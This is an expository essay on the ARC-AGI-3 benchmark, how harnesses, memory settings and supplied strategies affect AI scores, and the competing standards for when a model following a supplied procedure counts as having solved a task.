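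## ARC-AGI-3: scores with and without hand-built strategies

In the tests described so far, models were told their goal. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of computer games without instructions, so a player must discover the rules, and even the goal, by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to test AI systems, released it in March 2026. The Foundation wanted to measure discovery and decided to keep scores that depended on hand-built strategies off its official leaderboard.

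### Games without instructions

The launch report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player isn't told what the keys do or what the shapes represent. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. Random moves sometimes solve the first, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

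*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes one of the games, FT09. Clicking on a tile changes its colour. Small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once. The player has to work all of this out from how the grid responds.

The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols, and required every game to differ from existing video games. Models had probably learned the standard methods for Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi in training, but their training should include much less that applies to these games. The Foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, with 55 for testing commercial models (the "semi-private" set) and 55 for a competition. It included a game only if at least two people had completed it on their first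 encounter.

The score compares the number of actions the AI takes with the number people needed. If a typical successful person takes *h* actions on a level and the AI takes *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6, so an AI that clears only the first two levels, at human efficiency, scores 3/21, or 14%.

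The score counts exploratory moves as well as planned ones, so it covers both discovery and execution. But completing a level is imperfect evidence of discovery. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) points out that a player can finish a level while several explanations of its rules remain possible. Later levels partly guard against this, because a wrong explanation is more likely to fail when the rules combine.

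### The Foundation's rule and its reasons

At launch, every model on the official leaderboard got the same short prompt. It contained an instruction to play a game and win, directions for replying, and a note that the reply would be carried to the next turn. It included no advice or tools. The Foundation describes this as testing without a harness. The program that sends the grids and stores the history is still a harness in the broad sense, but it contains no method for playing.

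Developers can submit scores from other harnesses to a separate community leaderboard, which the Foundation does not normally verify.

The Foundation wanted to avoid two kinds of *overfitting*, which means fitting a system so closely to a test that its score is a poor measure of how it performs on anything else. One is *task-specific overfitting*, in which someone who knows particular games trains or configures a system for them and then tests it on the same games. To show how far this can go, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves, without discovering anything itself. Official scores therefore come only from private games.

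*Domain-specific overfitting* means fitting a system to a whole type of game. A developer might train a model on a huge number of imitation games, or write general advice on how to play games of that type. Keeping the test games private does not prevent this, since good advice would work on those too. The Foundation says it does not want to measure "the amount of human intelligence" that went into such a system.

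A good skill file also contains a person's method for a whole class of problems. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the problems solved, but it does matter when the score is supposed to measure whether the model can discover a method itself.

People disagree about which harnesses are specific to the benchmark. Soon after ARC-AGI-3 launched, the company Symbolica reported 36% on the public games with a harness in which one agent directed four others, called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver. In the online discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, one participant relayed the developers' view that the harness was not specific to the benchmark. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to its prompts.

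### One model, one harness and two games

Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses. The researchers could see only three games at the time, LS20, FT09 and VC33. The Foundation then tested the harnesses on all the public games. Its main example is a harness from Duke University, used with Claude Opus 4.6. On a variant of the game TR87, the harness raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

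The Foundation concluded that models can perceive the grids and use the reply format well enough to play, and that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to games they have not seen.

With outside help, Opus 4.6 played TR87 about as efficiently as a person, scoring 97.1%, so its original 0.0% was not a fixed limit. The game is not especially easy, either. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 6 of 12 people completed it, whereas all ten who tried R11L succeeded.

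However, the example doesn't support the conclusion about unseen games, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the builders could see. The harness worked on one of these unseen games and failed on the other. The two games were also chosen for their contrast, so they can't be used to estimate how often the harness helps.

The zero on BP35 could mean that the harness was wrong for the game or the game was too hard for Opus 4.6. A later result makes the second explanation more plausible. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Duke, reports that the newer Claude Fable 5, run in a harness of the same name, averaged 97.4% on the 25 public games, counting the better of up to two runs. No game can score above 100%, so a single zero would have limited the average to 96%. Fable 5 must therefore have made progress on BP35, although the group may have improved the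 harness in the meantime.

The conclusion about perception is also doubtful. PRO-LONG lets the model examine the grid with code, and its prompt recommends this because reading 64 by 64 cells directly can introduce errors. Success with such a harness doesn't show that a model can perceive the grid without code. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without being told the rules. The same model had scored 0.4% on the official test. The official test used other games, and the imitations were not exact because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. Even so, the result suggests that handling the grids was a large part of the difficulty.

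### A memory or a strategy

The contents of the Duke researchers' harness determine how much of the solution they supplied. Fox and colleagues published PRO-LONG's prompts in full. PRO-LONG was probably similar to the Duke harness in the Foundation's tests, since ARC Prize (2026) likened that harness to a competition entry that plays by writing and running Python, which PRO-LONG also allows.

PRO-LONG writes every action, grid and score to a log file, which the model can read, search and analyse with Python. About 30 lines of instructions explain that a rise in the score means a cleared level and that most games limit the number of steps. They suggest dividing the grid into connected shapes, guessing whether each is the player, a wall or a goal, and trying only one or two actions at a time when testing a new idea.

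These hints apply to the whole kind of game, so the Foundation has grounds for calling them domain-specific. But they don't include the rules of any particular game, so the model has to work out those rules and a plan for each level.

The log helped more than one might expect from a record of things the model had already seen. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with it and 24.0% without it, although both versions had the same coding tools and nearly the same hints. What the model could do with the log also mattered:

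| What GPT-5.5 could do with the log | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Read it | 23.1 |
| Also search it | 27.2 |
| Also run Python | 38.3 |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2 |

The same design also worked on NetHack, a dungeon game whose rules are well known. When GPT-5.6 played five games in a row, its best result averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The log is therefore a general memory tool, and the 17-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from it rather than a strategy.

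Harnesses with more detailed strategies scored little or no better than PRO-LONG. WorldModeler's prompt, about 600 lines long, tells the model to write a simulator of each game and keep updating it. It scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5, four points more than PRO-LONG. Under the current scoring rules, as applied by Fox and colleagues, Symbolica's team of agents scored 39.0% with Opus 4.6, three points less than PRO-LONG.

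One reason may be that the models came up with similar strategies by themselves. In M0R0, a maze game with two blocks to steer, GPT-5.5 wrote its own simulator, although PRO-LONG's prompt contains no instruction to write one. It used the simulator to search for routes of more than 50 moves and scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

All of these scores come from the public games, which developers could study while building their harnesses, so the harnesses may be partly fitted to those games.

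### Two settings that tripled a score

The strongest objections to the Foundation's rule concern memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes an investigation into why GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8%.

The engineers found two causes in the official harness. After every action, it discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the visible reply. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 earlier grids, while a game can take hundreds of actions.

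The engineers changed both settings. They kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long history instead of losing the start of it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

Neither setting gives the model a method or any information about the games, so the higher score is as unaided as the lower one. Under the official harness, the model had no access to its own earlier work. Human testers had no notepad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they were thinking a move earlier.

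OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, and some comparisons based on its result are misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%, but the two scores come from different harnesses and different games. It is unclear which games are easier, because the launch report describes the public set as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy says it is harder than the semi-private set.

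### Information that a model cannot look up again

Losing part of the history does not always matter. In *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026), a model saw a fact early in a task and had to use it much later. It could look the fact up again in only some versions of the task.

With the full history, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered correctly in all 200 trials of each version. When the harness kept only recent turns, the model still got all 200 right if it could look the fact up, but only 15 if it could not. Guessing among the ten possible answers would give about 20. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 200 right when it could look the fact up and 0 when it could not.

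A model cannot look up a rule it inferred earlier in a game, because the rule appears nowhere on the screen. It may be able to infer the rule again, but that takes more actions and lowers the score.

Lencevicius then changed the official harness one component at a time, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. The Standard harness invites the model to write notes in its replies. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own memory features, much like the settings in OpenAI's experiment.

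| Harness | Old turns | Invited to take notes | Earlier reasoning | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | Discarded | 9.2 |
| First variant | Summarised | Yes | Discarded | 63.1 |
| Second variant | Summarised | No | Discarded | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Kept | 71.8 |

Summaries and an invitation to take notes were enough for most of the improvement, even without the earlier reasoning. Lencevicius acknowledges that the exact contributions are uncertain. Each average is based on one run per game, and two runs of FT09 with the Standard harness scored 58% and 18%. Lencevicius also chose games on which the Provider Adapter was already known to help.

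Better memory did not help in every game. In R11L, the game that all ten human testers had completed, the model cleared only two of the six levels, whichever harness it used. It seems to have had trouble discovering the rules or planning with them, not just remembering them.

### Two official scores

The Foundation changed its policy in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the leaderboard would report results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, clearly labeled. GPT-6 Astra set a record with each, scoring 62.7% with the Standard and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

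The table shows how quickly official scores have risen on the semi-private games with the Foundation's common harness. The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Official score with the common harness (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |

In about six months, models went from almost no progress to solving much of the benchmark without a supplied strategy. Many reports made the rise look even steeper by comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that TNW's own coverage had made this mistake.

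The Foundation defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, and believes that a future general intelligence should succeed with it. The Standard harness makes comparisons fairer in one respect, because differences in Provider Adapter scores may partly reflect how well each company's software manages memory. But it also tests note-taking. Astra took notes well, inventing a compact notation for positions, rules and planned moves, and still scored 37 points lower than with the Provider Adapter.

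The Provider Adapter is the better test for the narrower question of whether a model can discover a game's rules without a person's strategy. It doesn't supply a strategy either, and a model using it is less likely to lose a rule it has discovered.

Companies have reported similar scores with fuller agent systems. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, and NVIDIA reports 100% for the same model in its own system. Both companies were promoting their products, and a single score for a whole system cannot show how much of it came from memory, tools or advice.

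### Harnesses that models build for themselves

If a harness is suspect because it contains people's strategies, a model could write it instead. Lehmann and Vahdati had nine combinations of model and reasoning effort build three harnesses each. Each model got a general coding program, documentation for the game interface and a way to call itself, but no advice on how to play.

Each harness played five public games. The model then read the records and scores and could revise any part of the harness's code. It went through this process twice. The researchers tested every version on 20 other public games, from which the model received no feedback.

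The results ranged from zero to nearly perfect, so some models could build a very good harness without a person's strategy. The models were much less reliable at improving a harness. The first versions averaged 24.5% on the 20 other games, and two rounds of revision raised that average by only 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 7.4). Fifteen of the 27 harnesses improved and 12 got worse.

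On the five practice games, the average gain was 8.4 points. The difference of 5.6 points measures how much the revisions fitted known games. This is the Foundation's first kind of overfitting, with a model doing the developer's work. SkillEvolver's rule about empty form fields was a similar failure.

The models also chose badly among their own versions. They were free to leave a harness unchanged but never did. Always picking the version that scored best on the practice games would have raised the gain on the other games to 4.5 points. Small changes in an individual harness's score mean little, because ten tests of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

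Harnesses developed with human guidance score 100% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, so much better designs exist. But their developers could test them on those same games, whereas Lehmann and Vahdati kept practice and test games separate.

A revised harness may also score higher because the revision process gives the model more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares automatic revision with repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Three models averaged 67.6% with the original harness and 69.7% after it was revised using feedback from the tests. They averaged 82.0% when they made five independent attempts with the original harness and the tests were used to pick a successful one.

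The result was the opposite on ARC-AGI-3, where the model scored 80% higher, in relative terms, when it revised the harness separately for each game than when it made repeated attempts with a fixed harness. Wang and colleagues suggest that this method suits such games because they give detailed feedback and require the player to adapt to unfamiliar rules.

This is compatible with the small gains that Lehmann and Vahdati found. A harness revised for one game can store what the model has learned about that game and doesn't need to work on any other. Lehmann and Vahdati asked for a harness that would help on new games, which requires a general method for discovering rules.

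### From outside programs into models

The Foundation expected its rule to matter less over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas will move from independent developers' harnesses into AI companies' harnesses, and finally into the models. Its example is chain of thought, which it says began as an outside harness around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and released it as part of o1. Newer models write out their reasoning without the worked examples that Wei and colleagues had to supply, which supports the prediction.

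Critics can use the same example against the rule. *momom2's Shortform* compares refusing harnesses to refusing chain of thought. In 2022, a leaderboard with such a rule would have missed an ability that models already had, and that anyone could bring out with a few examples, until developers built it into the models. That delay is reasonable for a test of what models do unaided, but it makes the score a poor guide to what people can already do with models.

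Some methods for ARC-AGI-3 are following the same path. OpenAI added retained reasoning and compaction to the test on its own in July, and by September they were part of an official condition, though they still depend on software around the model. Writing simulators has moved further, because models now do it without instructions. When the Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote a maze solver for the game TU93, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. WorldModeler's long prompt had included instructions to work in much this way.

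Once a method is inside a model, however, it is harder to tell how it got there. The model may have developed a general skill, or its developer may have trained it on thousands of games that imitate those in ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation would count as domain-specific overfitting. The Foundation believes something similar happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmarks' code for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

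Giving every model the same short prompt keeps a person's strategy out of the input, but the training data may still contain one. A high score on private games is therefore good evidence that a model discovered the rules of those games, but weaker evidence that it devised its own method for doing so.

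## When following a procedure counts as solving the task

A model has to discover the rules itself to do well on the private games of ARC-AGI-3. In most of the other experiments, people had already done part of the work. The table lists who did what in eight cases and what the researchers claimed.

| Case | Who found the method | Who chose it | Who carried it out | Who decided when to stop | Claim |
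|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN commands, 2022 | Researchers, though the model extended the splitting pattern | Researchers | Model, with a script to expand its answers | Harness | Zhou and colleagues: the model "can solve" SCAN |
| Long addition, 2022 | People, long ago | Researchers | Model | Model, using the supplied rule | Hattie Zhou and colleagues: the model learned the algorithm from the prompt |
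| Blocksworld stacking, 2024 | Researchers | Researchers | Model | Model | Stechly and colleagues: the models matched patterns and did not learn a general method |
| Tower of Hanoi with an algorithm, 2025 | People, long ago | Researchers | Model | Model | Shojaee and colleagues: the models could not reliably execute the algorithm |
| 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, 2025 | People, long ago | Researchers | Model, one move per call, with voting | Harness | Meyerson and colleagues: a system of models can execute a million steps |
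| Curated skill files, 2026 | People | Agent, from a few suitable files | Agent | Agent | Li and colleagues: curated skills raise pass rates |
| Skill∞, 2026 | Optimising agent that could read tests and solutions | Optimising agent | Agent | Agent | Tao and colleagues: skills written by a model can beat curated ones |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Model | Model | Model | The game | ARC Prize: with the Provider Adapter, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels |

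In the first five cases, people gave a model a method to carry out, but the researchers described the outcomes differently, as solving, learning, failing to learn, failing to execute and executing. The results differed, but so did the researchers' standards for giving a model credit, three of which are common.

### Right answers are enough

Under the *output standard*, a solver has solved a task if it reliably gives right answers to new problems of that kind, wherever the method came from. People apply this standard to each other. Almost every child learns long addition from a teacher, and we still say the child can add even though someone else worked out how to carry. Hattie Zhou and colleagues compare their prompts to the way schools teach such skills.

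Following a procedure counts as solving the task only if it works on problems that are new to the model. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that a giant table of memorised sums would not make a model competent at addition, because the table would be useless for any sum it lacked. They argue that a model with a general algorithm would be competent, even if people add in a different way. The addition prompt passes this test well, since the model handled sums far longer than those in the examples.

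The comparison with school is imperfect, though, because a child can still add the next day without the teacher's examples, whereas code-davinci-002 lost the method as soon as the prompt was gone. A closer comparison is an adult filling in a tax form with the instructions open. Most people would say this adult can fill in the form, but not that they know tax law. The difference hardly matters to a user who only wants the sums done, because they can include the prompt every time.

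### The solver has to find the method

By the *discovery standard*, a model that only follows someone else's method has not solved the task. The best-known argument for this view is about intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Two systems can be equally skilled even if one needed far more built-in knowledge or practice. Developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by adding knowledge or training data, so skill alone doesn't measure its intelligence.

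In one of Chollet's examples, an engineer studies a question from an intelligence test, works out how to solve it and writes the solution as a program. The program may get every such question right, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet sees ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests, as a real case of this. Someone who writes a SCAN prompt does something similar in English.

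Chollet also explains why people get more credit than programs for the same skill. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have learned it through a general ability that could be used to learn many other skills. A chess program's skill is not evidence of that ability.

*System-centric generalisation* is success in situations that are new to the system, while *developer-aware generalisation* requires that the situations also be new to its developers. On SCAN, the model translated longer commands than any in the translating prompt, which is system-centric generalisation. It was not developer-aware generalisation, because the researchers knew the whole grammar and no test command could have surprised them.

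Chollet's definition allows teaching. A system that learned to add from three examples would be an efficient learner. But the addition prompt left little for a model to learn, because it was written to spell out every rule the model might otherwise have had to guess.

One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency in acquiring skills, but agrees that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

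*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) defends discovery on different grounds. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually overtook those systems. Sutton therefore wants researchers to build agents that can discover things for themselves, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. The same has happened in Blocksworld, where newer models come up with the method that researchers wrote into prompts in 2024.

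Sutton's argument is about what researchers should build. It does not imply that a system containing human discoveries fails at its task, and Sutton grants that building human knowledge into a system always helps in the short term.

It can also be hard to tell which systems contain human discoveries. Sutton treats Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, as a victory for search over human knowledge. Chollet uses it as an example of a system made entirely of built-in knowledge. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Deep Blue relied less on an understanding of chess than its rivals did, but its developers still supplied everything it had.

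Leaving the method out of the prompt isn't enough to meet the discovery standard, because a model may remember the method from its training data, as probably happened with Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi. Of the eight cases in the table, only ARC-AGI-3 clearly meets the standard, and only for the rules of the games.

### The whole system gets the credit

By the *system standard*, the prompt, the model and the harness solve the task together. This matches how people use language models, since even a bare question reaches the model through some harness. The standard also allows for abilities that no single part has. Meyerson and colleagues use the term "multi-agent advantage" for cases where many small calls to a model can solve a problem that one large call cannot. Their example is the 20-disk puzzle, which a system built from calls to gpt-4.1-mini solved. This result does not show that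 gpt-4.1-mini can solve the puzzle by itself.

Saying that the whole system solved the task is uninformative unless someone also specifies what each part did. A calculator and a person who can press its buttons can together do long division, but that reveals little about the person.

### Searle's room

A task can count as solved under both the output standard and the system standard, even though the two imply different things about what the rule-follower can do. The philosopher John Searle illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with English rules for which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in. The rules identify the symbols only by shape. People outside send in questions about a story and get answers as good as a native speaker's. The person still understands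 no Chinese, and Searle concludes that running a program is never sufficient for understanding.

We can use the same story to ask about ability instead of understanding. By the output standard, the person can answer questions in Chinese, because the answers are right. By the system standard, only the person and the rules together can. Without the rules, the person cannot answer any of the questions, but can still follow other English rules about shapes. Similarly, code-davinci-002 got few long sums right without the supplied procedure.

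The usual objection to Searle is the *systems reply*, which grants that the person does not understand Chinese but holds that the whole system does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the story leads people to focus on the wrong agent. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work mentally. The person would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

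Memorising the rules does, however, let the person answer the questions without help, so the output and system standards now agree. For a language model, the equivalent is training. Developers can train a model on a procedure until it can do the task without the procedure in its prompt, but the model still did not discover the method.

In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Daniel Dennett accused Searle of misunderstanding the systems reply. He wrote that its defenders claim the whole system has powers that its parts lack, not that the system gives the person inside it new powers. Searle replied that this was beside the point, because neither the person nor the system has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols.

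Dennett's point holds for ability, whoever is right about meaning. The system made a million correct moves, but gpt-4.1-mini gained no new ability.

The analogy to Searle's Chinese room understates how much a rule-follower often has to do. Searle's rules cover every case, but the prompt for logic puzzles left the model to interpret clues about golfers and birds.

### Whether the model would have found the procedure anyway

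A supplied procedure matters less if the model would have come up with it on its own. That was probably true of the 20-disk puzzle, since Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy that models most often suggest. But code-davinci-002 probably wouldn't have come up with the decomposition for SCAN in 2022, since it failed most of the long commands without it. By 2025, some models needed only a few solved examples to translate most SCAN commands. The same prompt can therefore account for most of one model's success and very little of another's.

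"Most often" also allows for some failures. Suppose a model proposes a workable strategy 80% of the time, and the harness uses its first proposal for the whole run. One run in five would fail, even if the system voted carefully on each move. Voting on the strategy might help, but only if the model tends to propose a good one.

The model might not have a good strategy to propose for less familiar problems. Meyerson and colleagues take the division into steps as given, and say they do not know whether it is feasible to find such a division for every important problem.

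### Whether the same prompt works on other tasks

A prompt that works on only one task looks more like a solution written by a person than a prompt that works on many tasks does. "Let's think step by step" helps with many kinds of problem but contains no method for solving any of them. The SCAN prompts work only on SCAN. Drozdov and colleagues explain that eight splitting examples were enough because a grammar of only 20 rules generates all of SCAN's commands.

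But a model that succeeds with a narrow prompt may still have a general ability to follow instructions. In the test of 26 textbook algorithms, each set of instructions was useful for only one algorithm, yet GPT-4 followed all of them correctly, which is good evidence of that ability. Success with a single familiar procedure is much weaker evidence, because the model may have learned that procedure in training.

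### Whether people got the same instruction

Some help in a prompt may only match help that people received. The best-known example is *nested grammar*, where one clause sits inside another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although "cabinet" is closer. Lappin (2026) reviews the dispute over such sentences in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. Lakretz and colleagues tested seven models of the GPT-2 and RoBERTa families on them. The models were nearly perfect when the inner subject was right next to its verb, but fell below chance when a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet" came between them. People generally did better than the models on the longer sentences.

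Lampinen pointed out in 2022 that the comparison was unequal. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. Lampinen gave two versions of the Chinchilla model a prompt with two example sentences, which contained less information than the people's instructions. The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, did at least as well as people, and better on more complex sentences. The larger one, with 70 billion, beat people on almost every structure. Both improved significantly with eight examples.

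Chinchilla was a different model from those Lakretz and colleagues had tested, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the examples. But Chinchilla did better with eight examples than with two, which indicates that the examples mattered.

Later work has mostly supported the finding that models can outperform people on such sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that people averaged 28.3% on sentences chosen to be hard for them, while GPT-5 scored 88.9% when it could reason first. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen's argument that models have perfect access to large amounts of earlier text, whereas people rely on limited memory.

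That explanation leads to an objection. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that people know the grammar of deeply nested sentences but score low on them because they run out of working memory. It also argues that there is no reason to expect models to behave differently with more time and memory. The later results partly count against this second claim, because reasoning before answering improved the scores of sufficiently large models, though often not on sentences that mislead the reader about their structure.

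Lampinen's argument supports explaining a task to a model as clearly as to a person more strongly than it supports supplying a method. Example sentences show what kind of answer the experimenter wants, but they contain no procedure for finding the subject of a verb.

The concept of *task demands* helps separate the two kinds of help. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses the term for challenges unrelated to the ability being tested. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds a task demand. In the paper's experiments, models did worse when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one, or judge a sentence explicitly instead of having researchers measure the probability they assigned to it. The gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and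 less training, so a demanding format can make weak models look weaker than they are.

Some tests are meant to measure whether a model can find the method, while in others finding it is incidental to what is being measured. Meyerson and colleagues wanted to measure execution, so supplying the strategy removed an unrelated difficulty. Lake and Baroni wanted SCAN to test whether a model can find the rules, so a prompt that supplies them removes what the test was meant to measure.

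Researchers sometimes disagree about which demands are unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about letter puzzles that involve continuing a pattern such as ABC becoming ABE. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version required counting positions, which models do poorly without a program to help. Counting is arguably separate from analogy, but in a test of carrying out a procedure by hand, it may be part of the procedure.

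Equal instruction can also mean giving a model less help. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the people who tested its games had no training, no briefing on strategies and no outside tools. A model whose prompt contains strategies for the games has an advantage over these people.

Researchers who hold people and models to the same standard may still not know how people would behave. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) tested people to check an earlier study's assumption that they would do much worse with unhelpful instructions than with good ones. It found that researchers' intuitions about human behaviour were often wrong. People's response to the corrupted addition prompt is also uncertain. Hattie Zhou and colleagues took the model's failure as evidence that it was following the prompt, but some people might also follow the false equations, while others would fall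 back on the addition they learned at school.

### Whether the procedure contains the answers

The program that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human moves contains only answers. The alphabetical stacking prompt for Blocksworld contains little more than that. The SCAN prompts, by contrast, have 22 exemplars for 20,910 commands, so the model had to construct nearly all the translations.

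New test problems can show that a model is relying on a list of answers, because the list won't cover them. But a good method works on new problems no matter who discovered it, so success on them doesn't show whether the model found the method itself. Supplying a complete procedure can undermine a test of discovery more than leaking a few answers would, because the procedure solves every problem in the class.

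Chollet makes a similar point about computer programs. If someone has proved that a sorting program is correct, its success on a new list is not generalisation, because the outcome was never uncertain. When the prompt contains a correct procedure, the remaining uncertainty is whether the model can understand and follow it, which can be considerable, as the Blocksworld results showed.

### Two cases and three verdicts

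Long addition and the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi get different verdicts under the standards, even though in both cases people supplied a correct method for a well-known task and the model carried it out.

Code-davinci-002 could do long addition by the output standard, if 90.5% accuracy is reliable enough. It wrote the entire calculation in one answer and stopped by itself. Gpt-4.1-mini could not solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi by that standard, although it could find the next move. It never produced a whole solution, and without voting its small error rate would have made the run fail.

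Neither model meets the discovery standard, since both followed methods that people had supplied. GPT-4.1-mini might have suggested its strategy without being asked, but probably from memory.

Under the system standard, both tasks count as solved. The prompt and the model did the addition, and the prompt, the model and the voting harness solved the puzzle. The puzzle result is more impressive, but it provides less evidence about what the model could do alone.

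### Choosing the standard to fit the claim

These verdicts conflict only if "solved" has to mean the same thing each time. Researchers may supply the procedure if they claim that a model can execute a long one, but not if they claim that it can find one. If they claim that a product works, they should test the whole product. On this view, the right standard of evidence depends on the claim. Chollet partly agrees, writing that performance on a task is an entirely appropriate measure when the task itself is the goal.

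One objection is that researchers can wait for the results and then choose a convenient claim. The stacking prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 3.8% to 59.3%. An enthusiast could have reported that a short prompt improved planning more than fifteenfold, but Stechly and colleagues emphasised that accuracy collapsed on taller stacks. Claims can also become broader after publication, as when Cognizant presented its researchers' test of execution as a "reasoning task".

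The objection is serious, but researchers can't choose any claim they like, because different claims make different predictions. If a model can execute procedures in general, it should succeed with unfamiliar ones of similar length and difficulty. If it can discover the method, it should succeed without the procedure and on problems whose solutions were not in its training data. If it can do the task only as part of a system with a particular prompt and harness, it may fail when someone changes either one. A researcher who switches claims after seeing the results often has not tested the new claim's predictions.

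An established benchmark limits the choice further, because readers know what it was built to measure. "The model can solve SCAN" sounds like a claim about learning rules from examples. Zhou and colleagues described their method openly, but that short claim still suggests more than their experiment tested. It would have been accurate to say "The model can apply SCAN's rules when a prompt demonstrates them", and that would still have been a notable result in 2022.

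Critics can also change their standard to suit the result. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck's complaint that whenever someone got a computer to do something like play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Chollet thinks the critics had a point, because the intelligence belonged to the researchers who wrote the program. But a critic who would have accepted good checkers as proof of thinking, and rejects it only after a program succeeds, has changed the standard.

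## How to report results that depend on a supplied procedure

People who disagree about what counts as solving a task can still agree on what happened in an experiment if they know who did which part of the work. Researchers who supply a procedure should therefore publish the whole prompt and harness, and disclose who wrote the procedure and which test items that person had seen. They should also report scores with and without the procedure, and credit the model only with the work they left to it.

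### The full prompt and harness

A summary of a prompt isn't enough, because small details can change the score. Jojic and colleagues wrote two bubble-sort prompts with the same algorithm and the same example list, but accuracy was 74% with one and 100% with the other. On ARC-AGI-3, a single sentence inviting Gemini 3.8 Flash to take notes raised its score from 36.3% to 63.1%. Lencevicius also tried this sentence in the memory test, where the harness dropped a fact that the model needed later, and GPT-6 Luna's success rate rose from 7.5% to 28.5%.

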